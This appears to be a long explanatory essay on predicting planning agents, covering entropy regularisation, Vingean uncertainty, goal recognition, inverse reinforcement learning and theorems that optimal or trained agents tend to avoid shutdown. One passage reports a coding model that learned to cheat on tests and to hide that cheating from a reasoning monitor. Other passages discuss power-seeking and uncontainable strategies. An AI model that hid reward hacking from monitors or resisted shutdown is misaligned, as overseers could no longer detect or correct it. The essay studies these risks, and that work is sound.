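The jump was familiar before Xu's paper. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) observes that an optimal agent's choice typically does not vary smoothly with the reward, the discount or the transition probabilities, and gives this as one reason for using *entropy regularisation*. This changes the objective so that the agent benefits from being unpredictable. At each step it minimises

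c(s, a) − α · H

where H is the entropy of its choice, which is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The number α sets how much cost the agent will accept in exchange for randomness. The best policy is then to take action a with probability proportional to exp(−Q(s, a)/α), where Q now includes the entropy terms of later steps.

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α, but here the agent really does choose at random, however much the observer knows.

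For the robot, treating the road as its only choice and keeping the southern total at 7, the results are as follows.

| Northern total | Lowest total | Ordinary planner | Chance of north, α = 0.1 | Chance of north, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 6.0 | north | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 6.9 | 6.9 | north | 73% | 52% |
| 7.0 | 7.0 | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 7.1 | 7.0 | south | 27% | 48% |
| 8.0 | 7.0 | south | under 0.1% | 27% |

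The probabilities no longer jump, though with α = 0.1 they still move quickly near the tie. Xu proves a general limit. If step costs change by at most e, the probability of any action, or group of actions, in a given state changes by at most

e / [ 2α(1 − γ) ].

The proof reuses the contraction argument, which still works with the entropy terms included, and then shows that under the Boltzmann formula a small change in Q causes a proportionally small change in probability.

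The drawback is that the agent is designed to sometimes take the higher-cost road. In the first row, with α = 1, its average cost is 6.27 instead of 6. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states more generally that regularisation introduces an error, and that the new best policy may not be optimal for the original reward. Xu warns that a language model trained this way may give blander, less decisive answers, and may sometimes produce flawed ones that the reward function penalises only slightly.

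When the robot's choice is partly random, a small error about cost does less harm to the observer's forecast. Suppose the observer thinks the northern road costs 6.9 when it really costs 7.1. If the robot is an ordinary planner, they predict north with complete confidence and are wrong on every trip. If the robot has α = 1, they predict north with a probability of 52% when the true figure is 48%. Over a hundred trips they will forecast the traffic on each road well, but they will still be wrong about roughly half of the individual trips.

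Making an agent's choices less sensitive to errors can make them much less certain. With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit on the change in probability is 0.5/α, so guaranteeing that no probability moves by more than 5 percentage points requires α = 10. But at α = 10, an agent with two options whose regularised totals differ by 2 still picks the worse one 45% of the time. Under the same errors, an observer can be certain of an ordinary planner's choice once the gap exceeds 2. Regularisation therefore makes decisions with large gaps less predictable, and it helps mainly near ties, where the observer had no certainty. Penalties that make an agent less random have the opposite effect.

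### Tests on language models

Xu also ran perturbation experiments on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model that handles text and images. The training used three kinds of prompts (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model to score the answers. Model-1 and Model-2 had the same prompts in the same proportions, and the only difference was a slight change to the safety reward model, but they performed quite differently on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data. For Model-3, Xu kept Model-1's reward models but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Model-3 also performed very differently from Model-1.

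These results fit the theory but don't test it closely. Xu calls the change to the reward model slight without giving its size, so we have no value of e to put into the formulas. There is also no evidence that the model's options were nearly tied. Removing prompts changes the training data but not the reward functions, so it isn't the kind of change the theorem describes.

The theorem also concerns the exact optimum, but training may stop short of it. Xu acknowledges that training noise makes two runs drift apart. Separating that noise from the effect of the reward would require several runs of Model-1 with identical rewards, but the comparison is between single models. The most distinctive prediction is that two models can earn nearly the same reward while behaving very differently. Benchmark scores on new tasks can't test this because they measure neither the training reward nor the models'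 individual choices.

The training also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, with a coefficient of 0.001. This penalty smooths the policy in much the same way as an entropy bonus, so strictly speaking a true jump shouldn't occur. In practice, though, the coefficient is too small to guarantee much smoothness. If we use it as α in Xu's formula, a change of 0.002 in the reward is enough to allow a complete change of behaviour, even if we ignore all later steps.

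Xu interprets other groups' results as policy jumps too. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI took a coding model that had learned to cheat on its tests and penalised it during training whenever a monitor caught signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model cheated less often, but when it did cheat, the monitor almost never caught it. This is a striking change of strategy, but Xu concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown, and a large change can alter the best policy even if no policies were tied for best beforehand. Xu also lists the lack of systematic empirical validation as a limitation of the theory.

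A more direct test of the cost-gap condition comes from *greedy decoding*, where a language model always outputs the token with the highest score. This involves no reward, and it isn't planning because the model doesn't compare futures, but it also ends by taking the best option on a list. Processing a prompt alongside others changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding then alters the scores very slightly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 choices by a small model when it processed text alone and in batches of 32. The chosen token changed 62 times, always among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. Repeating the run without batching changed nothing.

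Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed choice can alter later ones. If each choice independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer would have about an 85% chance of containing at least one change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how often whole answers to mathematics problems changed. With 16-bit numbers in the BF16 format, over 90% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers differed in some way between computing set-ups that should have given identical results. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% did.

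Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then tried to widen the gaps by penalising a model during training whenever its top two scores were too close. They set the target gap at nearly twice the largest disturbance they had measured, for the same reason that the cost-gap condition has a factor of two. The share of answers that differed between single and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining changes happened at the same small gaps as before, so training had made near-ties rarer but had not made the model more reliable when one occurred.

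## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

An observer who has the agent's exact cost function, a perfect map and the starting state may still be unable to predict its next move, because the agent searches better than they do. For example, someone watching a chess program can know the rules and see the whole board, but nobody can follow every line of play to its end.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If you could foresee every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they can't have foreseen its moves in their heads. But they knew it would play to win, because they had written a search that favours moves leading to good positions. Vingean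 uncertainty is Arbital's term for being unsure what an agent will do but confident about where its actions will lead. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write his story about a superhumanly intelligent character.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. He would predict the same if they started from another part of the city.

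The passenger and the chess spectator are uncertain for different reasons. The passenger lacks a map. With one, he could probably work out most of the turns, so the driver can be unpredictable to him without being cleverer. The spectator has all the facts and lacks only the ability to work out what follows from them. One of Yudkowsky's commenters compared the driver to a thermostat, since we can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather. Better search is therefore only one reason why an agent's results can be easier to predict than its actions.

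### Why move forecasts don't add up to an outcome forecast

Suppose an observer assigns a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. Arbital describes a second player, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but should expect RandomBlue to play much worse.

For example, the observer might assign a total probability of 2% on each turn to moves that seem to throw away a piece, in case one of them has a benefit the observer can't see. Over 40 turns, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of playing at least one such move. Deep Blue plays one only when its search has found a benefit. The opponent should therefore expect to lose sooner after a very surprising move from Deep Blue, but to win sooner after the same move from RandomBlue.

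*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains how someone can predict the result of a game with fully known rules without predicting the moves. The rules determine the consequences of every move, but nobody has worked them all out, and a stronger player knows more of them. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, it is evidence about consequences we don't know.

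The Boltzmann model may fairly summarise an observer's ignorance about a strong planner's next move. But if observers forecast the whole game by drawing one move after another from the model, they are forecasting RandomBlue's result. They have to forecast the outcome separately, using what they know about the agent's goal and skill. Yudkowsky says he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, the best move he could find himself, but would give Kasparov a higher chance of winning.

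Another commenter objected that we can also predict where a pinball will end up without predicting its bounces. A third replied that we could work out from the probabilities of every bounce that the ball reaches the bottom. But we couldn't work out from the probabilities of each of Kasparov's moves that he wins.

### What the outcome forecast depends on

To predict that he will catch his flight, Yudkowsky's passenger has to assume that the friend driving him wants him to catch it, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there, and that some road to the airport is open. In chess, a program often has no way to force a win, since its opponent may plan equally well, and two copies of the same program can't both win. When strong planners want incompatible results, an observer who knows only their goals can't predict the outcome.

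Even an observer who is bad at finding low-cost plans can make definite predictions about a planner that always finds the minimum. Suppose the planner is a delivery robot and the observer has found one route that costs 7. The robot's own route will then cost at most 7. If no step has a negative cost and the outcome of every action is certain, the robot also won't take any step that costs more than 7. So if driving through a flower bed costs 50, the observer can rule it out without knowing the route.

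This works only for harms that the cost function includes. If driving through the flower bed doesn't increase the cost, we can know that the parcel will arrive without knowing whether the flowers will survive. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the general point that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. A planner doesn't choose among those paths at random, so we can't infer that its path will probably be bad, but an observer who knows only the destination can't assume it will be good. The airport passenger expects his friend to stay off the pavement because he knows much more about his friend than where they are going.

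### Running a copy, imitating and checking

The Deep Blue argument is about people predicting moves in their heads. An observer who runs a copy of the program, or of any other planner, can predict its choice exactly. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the observer could also use the copy to play as well as Deep Blue.

Running a copy of the agent takes as long as running the original, unless the observer has a faster machine. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) treats prediction as knowing a shortcut to the outcome, and argues that there aren't enough shortcuts for most processes to have one. To see several moves ahead, the observer also has to predict the opponent's replies or the traffic. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that an AI system's outputs can contain randomness, so the same input may not produce the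 same output twice. To reproduce the agent's output, the copy would need the same random numbers.

An observer who has no copy of the agent can train a model to imitate it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on chess positions taken from 10 million games and scored by the engine Stockfish 16. The networks then estimated Stockfish's scores for new positions without searching. A small network with 9 million parameters picked Stockfish's top move 63% of the time. The largest, with 270 million, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, but in a tournament among programs it was rated 412 points below Stockfish. Under the usual formula, that gap means it would score about 9% of the points against Stockfish.

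This supports a weaker form of the Deep Blue argument, in which being able to predict some of a strong player's moves gives you some of its strength. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports the same pattern in seven other chess programs. They matched Stockfish's move between 21% and 40% of the time, and with one exception, the programs that matched it more often had higher ratings.

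An observer may not need to predict a plan if the agent has to show it before acting. Checking that a 20-turn solution to a Rubik's Cube works takes 20 turns. Finding one by trying every sequence of that length could mean going through about 10^25 sequences, since there are 18 possible turns at each step. It's much harder to check that a plan minimises the cost function, because that means ruling out every alternative.

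*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tested whether people can learn from plans they couldn't find. Four grandmasters looked for the moves chosen by AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and found between 0% and 38% of them. After studying AlphaZero's calculations, all four improved, finding between 42% and 58% on new puzzles of the same kinds. Each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain, 6 points, could easily be luck. One grandmaster, who had chosen a natural bishop move, saw AlphaZero's line and called its alternative clever because it provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's position later.

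Checking an agent's plan in advance can fail too. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. In the strong form, the agent uses facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if we saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool it.

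An agent can be uncontainable without being more capable than the observer, if it searches options that people tend to overlook. It can also be containable in one setting but not in another. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. Yudkowsky warns that such confidence depends on knowing all the actions available to the program. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can only draw against a competent human, unless it finds a way to use its circuits as a radio and bribe a bystander to interfere.

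### Does greater intelligence mean less predictability?

Yampolskiy offers a proof that people can't predict a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition. He adds a rule of thumb that an observer's surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence.

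The proof shows at most that a person working unaided can't predict every decision. The subtitle of the published version of *Unpredictability of AI* limits the claim to "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and he cites several people who think we could predict a good deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that we could forecast the broad shape of a world run by superintelligences from the values their creators are likely to have. Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics rule out some futures. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes with no shortcut in their details become predictable if we follow only their large-scale behaviour. The proof doesn't address predictions of outcomes like these.

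In the forum essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the idea that outcomes can be predicted. They suspect a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability. They argue that no intelligent system can be certain what its deliberation will conclude before it deliberates. If a simple procedure could predict with certainty whether an AI's behaviour would stay within safe limits, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and would know a result of its deliberation in advance. They conclude that no such procedure can exist.

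The first premise seems too strong, because an agent can be certain about one feature of its decision without knowing the whole decision. The delivery robot can use the flower-bed argument on itself to establish, before comparing any routes, that it won't drive through the flower bed, because a route with a cost of 7 exists. It still has to deliberate to find out which route it will take.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum might accept this example, since they grant that knowing an AI's hard-wired utility function would solve the prediction problem. They worry about trained systems, whose designers don't write in such a function. They concede that their argument doesn't affect probabilistic prediction, because people often predict their own decisions with high confidence. They also concede that they have no rigorous proof of the trade-off. One of them, posting as Max_He-Ho, told commenters that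 the prediction argument is about what we can know, not how likely a disaster is.

A follow-up essay, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, gives a reason to expect a trade-off. More intelligent agents have better world models, so an observer with a worse model can't reproduce their choices. According to the essay, the observer is unlikely to make up for this by using a simpler or faster model, because intelligent agents face pressure to make their own models simple and fast.

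However, a better world model can also make an agent easier to predict. Suppose a robot and its observer both have accurate maps. The robot will take the lowest-cost route, which the observer can compute. If the robot's map had mistakes, the observer would need to know them to predict its route. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is also easier to predict than a beginner, at least when only one move avoids defeat. Arbital accepts that Vingean uncertainty may break down in a domain simple and closed enough for us to know the best play. The trade-off is more plausible when the agent is already better than the observer and continues to improve.

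*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, bases a different impossibility claim on the theory of computation. A program that runs a second program and then does something harmful will do the harm only if the second program finishes. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish, so none can decide for every program whether it is safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a research centre on existential risk, replies that this rules out a checker for *all* programs, but engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do. They could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. For example, a planner with a fixed time limit always finishes. CSER adds that a system may still be too complex to predict in practice.

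### How limited search adds uncertainty

An observer who searches better than the agent can also mispredict it, as with the earlier robot that looked only one step ahead. In the following example, lengthening the search changes the robot's choice twice. All roads are one-way, so the robot can't turn back.

| Route | First leg | Second leg | Third leg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
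| South, by the bridge | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| South, by the tunnel | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

A robot that looks one leg ahead compares costs of 1 and 3 and goes north. If it looks two legs ahead, north costs 7, the bridge 5 and the tunnel 7, so it goes south. If it looks three legs ahead, it goes north again. The cost function is the same each time. Looking two legs ahead also gives a worse result than looking one leg ahead, so an observer can't assume that a little more search will bring an agent closer to the best choice.

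At the depot, the same robot plans to take the bridge. After the first leg it can see one leg further, and the bridge now costs 2 + 5 = 7, while the tunnel costs 4 + 2 = 6. So the robot abandons its plan and takes the tunnel, for a total cost of 9. Nothing unexpected happened on the road, but even an observer who had read the robot's plan at the depot would have mispredicted its second move.

Practical planners reduce this problem by adding a heuristic estimate at the point where the search stops, such as the score from a chess program's evaluation function. If the estimate were perfect, looking one step ahead would be enough. If it is wrong by at most w, and the planner looks h steps ahead, discounting shrinks the effect of the error to γ^h · w. By the same reasoning as for errors in the costs, the planner is certain to pick the best action when

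cost gap > 2 · γ^h · w

With γ = 0.9 and w = 5, the gap has to exceed 9 if the planner looks one step ahead, 3.5 if it looks ten steps ahead and 1.2 if it looks twenty. So deeper search can make the agent more predictable to an observer who knows the best action. Without discounting, this guarantee doesn't improve with depth.

The search method also matters. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes the two main methods in chess. Stockfish 17 uses alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes it worse than a move it has already found. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations, more of them for moves that look promising.

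The computing budget can change the choice too. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish 16 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and with 1.5 seconds for the whole position. A position has about 30 legal moves on average, so the two settings used roughly the same total time. Stockfish was rated 2711 with the first setting and 2935 with the second, a difference that corresponds to the stronger setting winning about 78% of the points. An observer running a copy would therefore have to match both the program's total time and how it divides that time. AlphaZero was rated 2470 with 400 simulations per move, while its two networks were rated 1992 and 1777 without search.

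In the classic form of Monte Carlo tree search, each simulation continues with random moves, which makes the agent's choice partly random. (AlphaZero avoids most of this randomness by using a network's estimate instead.) Suppose the robot judges its original two roads, with true costs 6 and 7, by averaging simulated trips whose costs vary with a standard deviation of 3. With 10 simulations per road, it picks the worse road 23% of the time, and two identical copies of the robot with different random numbers would disagree on 35% of trips. With 100 simulations per road, it picks the worse road about 1% of the time, and the copies disagree on about 2% of trips.

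Choosing afresh at every move can prevent a strong agent from reaching its goal. The networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained had no memory of their earlier moves. In an overwhelmingly winning position, several moves would score close to 100%, and a network might begin one winning plan and switch to another on its next turn. In a game against a human, the 9-million-parameter network had a forced win in three moves but played the first move of a win in five. Some winning positions ended in draws or losses, because a longer game gives more chances for a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. A cost of 1 per move would also distinguish the two plans, which would cost 3 and 5, if the network's scores were precise enough to reflect the difference.

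## Predicting an agent whose cost function is unknown

Someone who sees a delivery robot leave its depot may not know which customer it is heading for, or whether it is making a delivery at all. Without knowing its cost function, they can't repeat the robot's search or work out which steps it would avoid. They can still try to infer its goal from what it has done so far. If it hasn't done anything yet, they can ask which actions would be best under most of the cost functions it might have.

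### Inferring a goal from the first moves

*Goal recognition* means working out an agent's goal from its actions. Older methods compared the actions with a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner use a planner instead. The observer lists the goals the agent might have. For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. Let d be the cost with the observed actions minus the cost without them. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability that an agent with this goal would act as observed is

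1 / [ 1 + exp(βd) ].

If d is negative, an agent with this goal would have paid more by acting differently, so the goal makes the observed actions likely.

Suppose the robot turns left out of the depot and could be delivering to customer A or customer B. The lowest-cost route to A has a cost of 6 with the left turn and 8 without it, so d = −2 and, at β = 1, a robot going to A turns left with probability 0.88. The lowest-cost route to B has a cost of 9 with the left turn and 7 without it, so d = 2 and a robot going to B turns left with probability 0.12. If both customers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot is going to A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 88%. If nine parcels in ten go to B, that probability is 45%.

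The observer can now predict that the parcel will probably reach A and that the robot will probably follow the lowest-cost route to A that begins with a left turn.

The method can also distinguish between goals that an observed move serves equally well. Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, at a cost of 1 per move, and its first move is up. One possible goal is four squares directly above the agent. Two others are also above it, one to the left and one to the right. The move is on a lowest-cost path to each of the three goals. But avoiding it would add 2 to the cost of reaching the goal directly above and nothing to the cost of reaching the others. At β = 1, the goal directly above gets a probability of 47% and the others get 27% each.

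Early predictions can be wrong when the agent wanders. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent takes a roundabout path to one of six goals, labelled A to F. After three moves, the method favours A, B and C. After seven, it favours C and D. It settles on E, the agent's actual goal, only after eleven.

Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on a package-delivery problem with ten possible goals, using agents that followed optimal plans. After seeing 30% of the agent's actions, an observer using an optimal planner always ranked the true goal top, usually without a tie, but took about 18 minutes per problem. With a planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the observer took 5 seconds and ranked the true goal top 87% of the time.

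### Faster comparisons, and what they leave out

*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) simplifies the calculation by replacing the lowest-cost plan that omits the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan overall. The two plans usually have the same cost. If the observed actions have taken the agent off every lowest-cost route, then any lowest-cost route omits those actions. The costs are also equal if the agent is on one lowest-cost route but could have taken another.

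The formulas differ only when every lowest-cost route includes the observed actions, as with customer A. The lowest-cost route to A has a cost of 6, so the simpler formula gives d = 0 instead of −2. The probability of A falls from 88% to 81%, but A still ranks first. The ranking can change only if the actions also fit a lowest-cost route to some other goal. In the grid example, the simpler formula gives each of the three goals a probability of one third.

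Masters and Sardina then show that, for navigation, the observer can rank the goals without knowing which path the agent took to its current position. The cost of reaching a goal along the observed path is the cost so far plus the cost from the current position to that goal. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. The observer can therefore rank the goals by the cost from the current position to each goal minus the cost from the start to that goal.

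One example is a security team watching an airport terminal. The team can estimate which gate a passenger is heading for without following them to the newsagent and the coffee stand. It can also calculate in advance how close to a gate someone must be for that gate to be their most likely destination. Suppose gate A is 100 metres from the entrance, gate B is 80 metres from it, and the gates are 60 metres apart. The radius around A is half of 60 + 100 − 80, or 40 metres. If both gates were equally likely to begin with, anyone within that radius is more likely to be going to A than to B.

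This efficiency makes predictions worse when people change their minds. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza, 2020) describes an agent that sets off in one direction and then starts to loop back. Someone who sees the whole path would consider the goal it is now turning towards likely, but the cost formulas rank two other goals above it. Even the formulas that use the whole path reduce it to two costs per goal.

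Duhamel and colleagues calculate how much closer each move brings the agent to each goal, and train a neural network to decide how much weight the early moves deserve. This was more accurate than either a cost formula or a network alone. Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, had found that networks alone could outperform cost formulas on five artificial benchmarks. However, a network needs many examples of agents whose goals are known, and three of the four networks in their navigation test were tested on the map they had trained on. A cost formula doesn't need such examples, so an observer with a floor plan can use one straight away in an unfamiliar building.

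### Agents that fail to reach their goal

Suppose an agent in a maze wants a blue gem. It uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, and then finds that it needs another key it can no longer get. No plan that includes this mistake reaches the gem, so Ramírez and Geffner's method would wrongly rule out the gem as the agent's goal.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, handle such cases by modelling the agent's search. They assume that the agent examines a limited number of states, follows a partial plan to a promising one, and then plans again. The observer's program keeps several guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program gives less weight to guesses that don't match its moves and extends the plans in the others. In the maze, it settled on the blue gem as the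 goal when the agent unlocked the first door on the way to it. An observer with this model can predict what the agent will try to do and that it will fail, perhaps early enough to help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal in ten runs through such mazes, including six runs that were inefficient or failed. The program's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a method based on Boltzmann-noisy actions. The noisy-action method treats turning back as a fairly likely accident, so it kept favouring a goal after the agent had turned away from it.

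The program is less accurate when it assumes the wrong search method for the agent. In a task where the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, the program identified the right word 87% of the time after three quarters of the moves. Accuracy fell to 43% when the agent used a cruder heuristic than the program assumed. It was 73% with human players, so the program's model of how the agent searches doesn't have to be exact.

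The observer may also have the wrong model of the environment. Pereira, Vered and colleagues, in *Goal Recognition over Nominal Models*, tested goal recognition with a neural network trained on recorded movements to model how the environment works. Recognition was good with the true model but worse with the learned one, because the network sometimes generalised poorly.

### Why many cost functions fit the same behaviour

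All these methods start from a list of possible goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead aims to infer a whole reward function from behaviour, but for several reasons behaviour can't determine which reward function the agent has.

One difficulty is that a choice shows only that the option taken costs no more than the alternatives. If the robot takes a northern road that costs 6, the observer learns that the southern road costs at least 6, but it might cost 7 or 70. Suppose the northern road then closes, and the robot can take either the southern road or a ferry that costs 20. It will take the southern road if that costs 7 and the ferry if the road costs 70. The observer could not have predicted which from anything the robot did before the closure.

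Costs can also cancel out. Suppose a second cost function adds 5 when the robot arrives at a junction and subtracts 5 when it leaves. Every trip to the door costs the same as before, so the robot makes the same choices. But the choices can differ if the robot has a parcel that it can deliver at either the northern junction or the door. Under the original cost function, the junction costs 2 and the door costs 6, so the robot stops at the junction. Under the second, stopping at the junction costs 7 and the door still costs 6, so the robot goes on to the door.

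Sometimes two possible goals would lead to the same behaviour in every situation the observer has seen. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted everything the agent did. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

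Finally, an observer can mistake bad planning for an unusual goal. The robot that looks only one step ahead took a northern road costing 2 + 6 instead of a southern road costing 3 + 4. A robot that searches to the end of each road would make the same choice if its cost function added 2 for going south. If the cost of the second northern leg rises by 10, the short-sighted robot still goes north, but the other robot goes south.

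Some of these ambiguities don't matter for prediction. An agent that picks the plan with the *highest* total cost, but whose costs all have their signs reversed, will always behave exactly like an ordinary cost-minimiser, so an observer can predict either one without knowing which it is. The difference matters more to someone who wants to help the agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that machines will learn not to treat people's failures as evidence that they never wanted to succeed.

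An observer can predict an agent's next choice without knowing its cost function if the same action minimises every cost function that fits the agent's past behaviour. Otherwise, the observer has to judge how likely each of those functions is.

### What most cost functions recommend

The *instrumental convergence thesis*, which Bostrom stated in 2012, is that certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples are staying in operation, protecting one's current goals from change, and acquiring resources and information. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, still described the empirical evidence as limited, and much of the debate has been about what can be proved.

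Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose the delivery robot has finished work. It can stay at the depot, the northern junction or the southern junction, or it can let someone switch it off permanently. Each of these four states has an hourly cost, and the robot minimises its long-run average cost. The observer knows only that the costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order.

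The robot's four possible states can be ordered by cost in 24 ways. The robot lets someone switch it off only if being off has the lowest cost, which is true in 6 of these orders. In the other 18, it avoids being switched off. It doesn't need to fear shutdown to do this, because three of the four states that could have the lowest cost require it to stay on.

The general theorem covers every way of shuffling the values of any reward function among the states. Suppose that one action leaves the agent with all the options a second action would, after relabelling the states, and perhaps more. Then at least as many of the shuffled functions favour the first action as favour the second. The proof pairs each function that favours the second action with one that favours the first, obtained by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

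This requires several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
- Rewards depend only on the state.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The environment has the necessary symmetry, meaning that one set of options contains a copy of the other.

The theorem holds for every discount only if the copy includes everything that happens along the way, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments meet this condition. For agents that care only about their long-run average cost, the comparison need only cover the places where they could stay and the loops they could repeat. Shutdown is a single place that the agent can't leave, so this version applies if it can reach at least two other places to stay by remaining on.

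Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man with its usual rules but an unknown reward function. If moving left means immediate death and other moves don't, an observer can predict that an agent maximising its average reward will probably not go left. The observer can't tell from the theorem where the agent will go instead, or whether it will interfere with anyone else, which the researchers leave as an open question.

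In the theorem, "most" means most shuffles, with every shuffle counted equally, but designers don't choose cost functions by shuffling numbers. An engineer who wants the robot to accept being switched off can choose one of the six suitable orders. Turner and colleagues reply that in practice it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Having more power and choosing it

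Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = [ (1 − γ) / γ ] · E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

Here V(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two numbers. With three states to choose from, its power approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

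An agent can be more likely to pick the action that gives it less power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. A robot could face the same numbers when choosing between two roads. The northern road leads to three parking places, one nearby and two a long way round, while the southern road leads straight to those two. The northern road gives more options, but a robot that takes the shortest road to the best place goes north only when the nearby place is best, which is one time in three.

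In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They require only that an agent is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its goal can change its choice. A robot that always drove north, whatever its cost function, would not be retargetable. They show that many kinds of decision-making meet this condition, including some that involve learning, so an observer can expect even suboptimal agents to tend to seek power.

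### Counting only the goals that fit the training

An observer who has seen the agent in training can exclude some goals, but this may not help much. Suppose the finished robot has always parked at the northern junction, so that place must have a cost of 1. Only 6 of the 24 orders fit. If the junction then closes, being off has the lowest remaining cost in 2 of those 6 orders, or one third. An observer who had never seen the robot park would also have put the probability at one third, because knowing which place has the lowest cost doesn't help to order the others.

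Krakovna and Kramar turn this reasoning into a theorem about trained agents. They assume that the agent's goal after training is drawn at random from all the reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and can either shut down or carry on. They prove that if there are n states it could reach and keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. The bound is two thirds with two such states, as for the robot, and 90% with nine.

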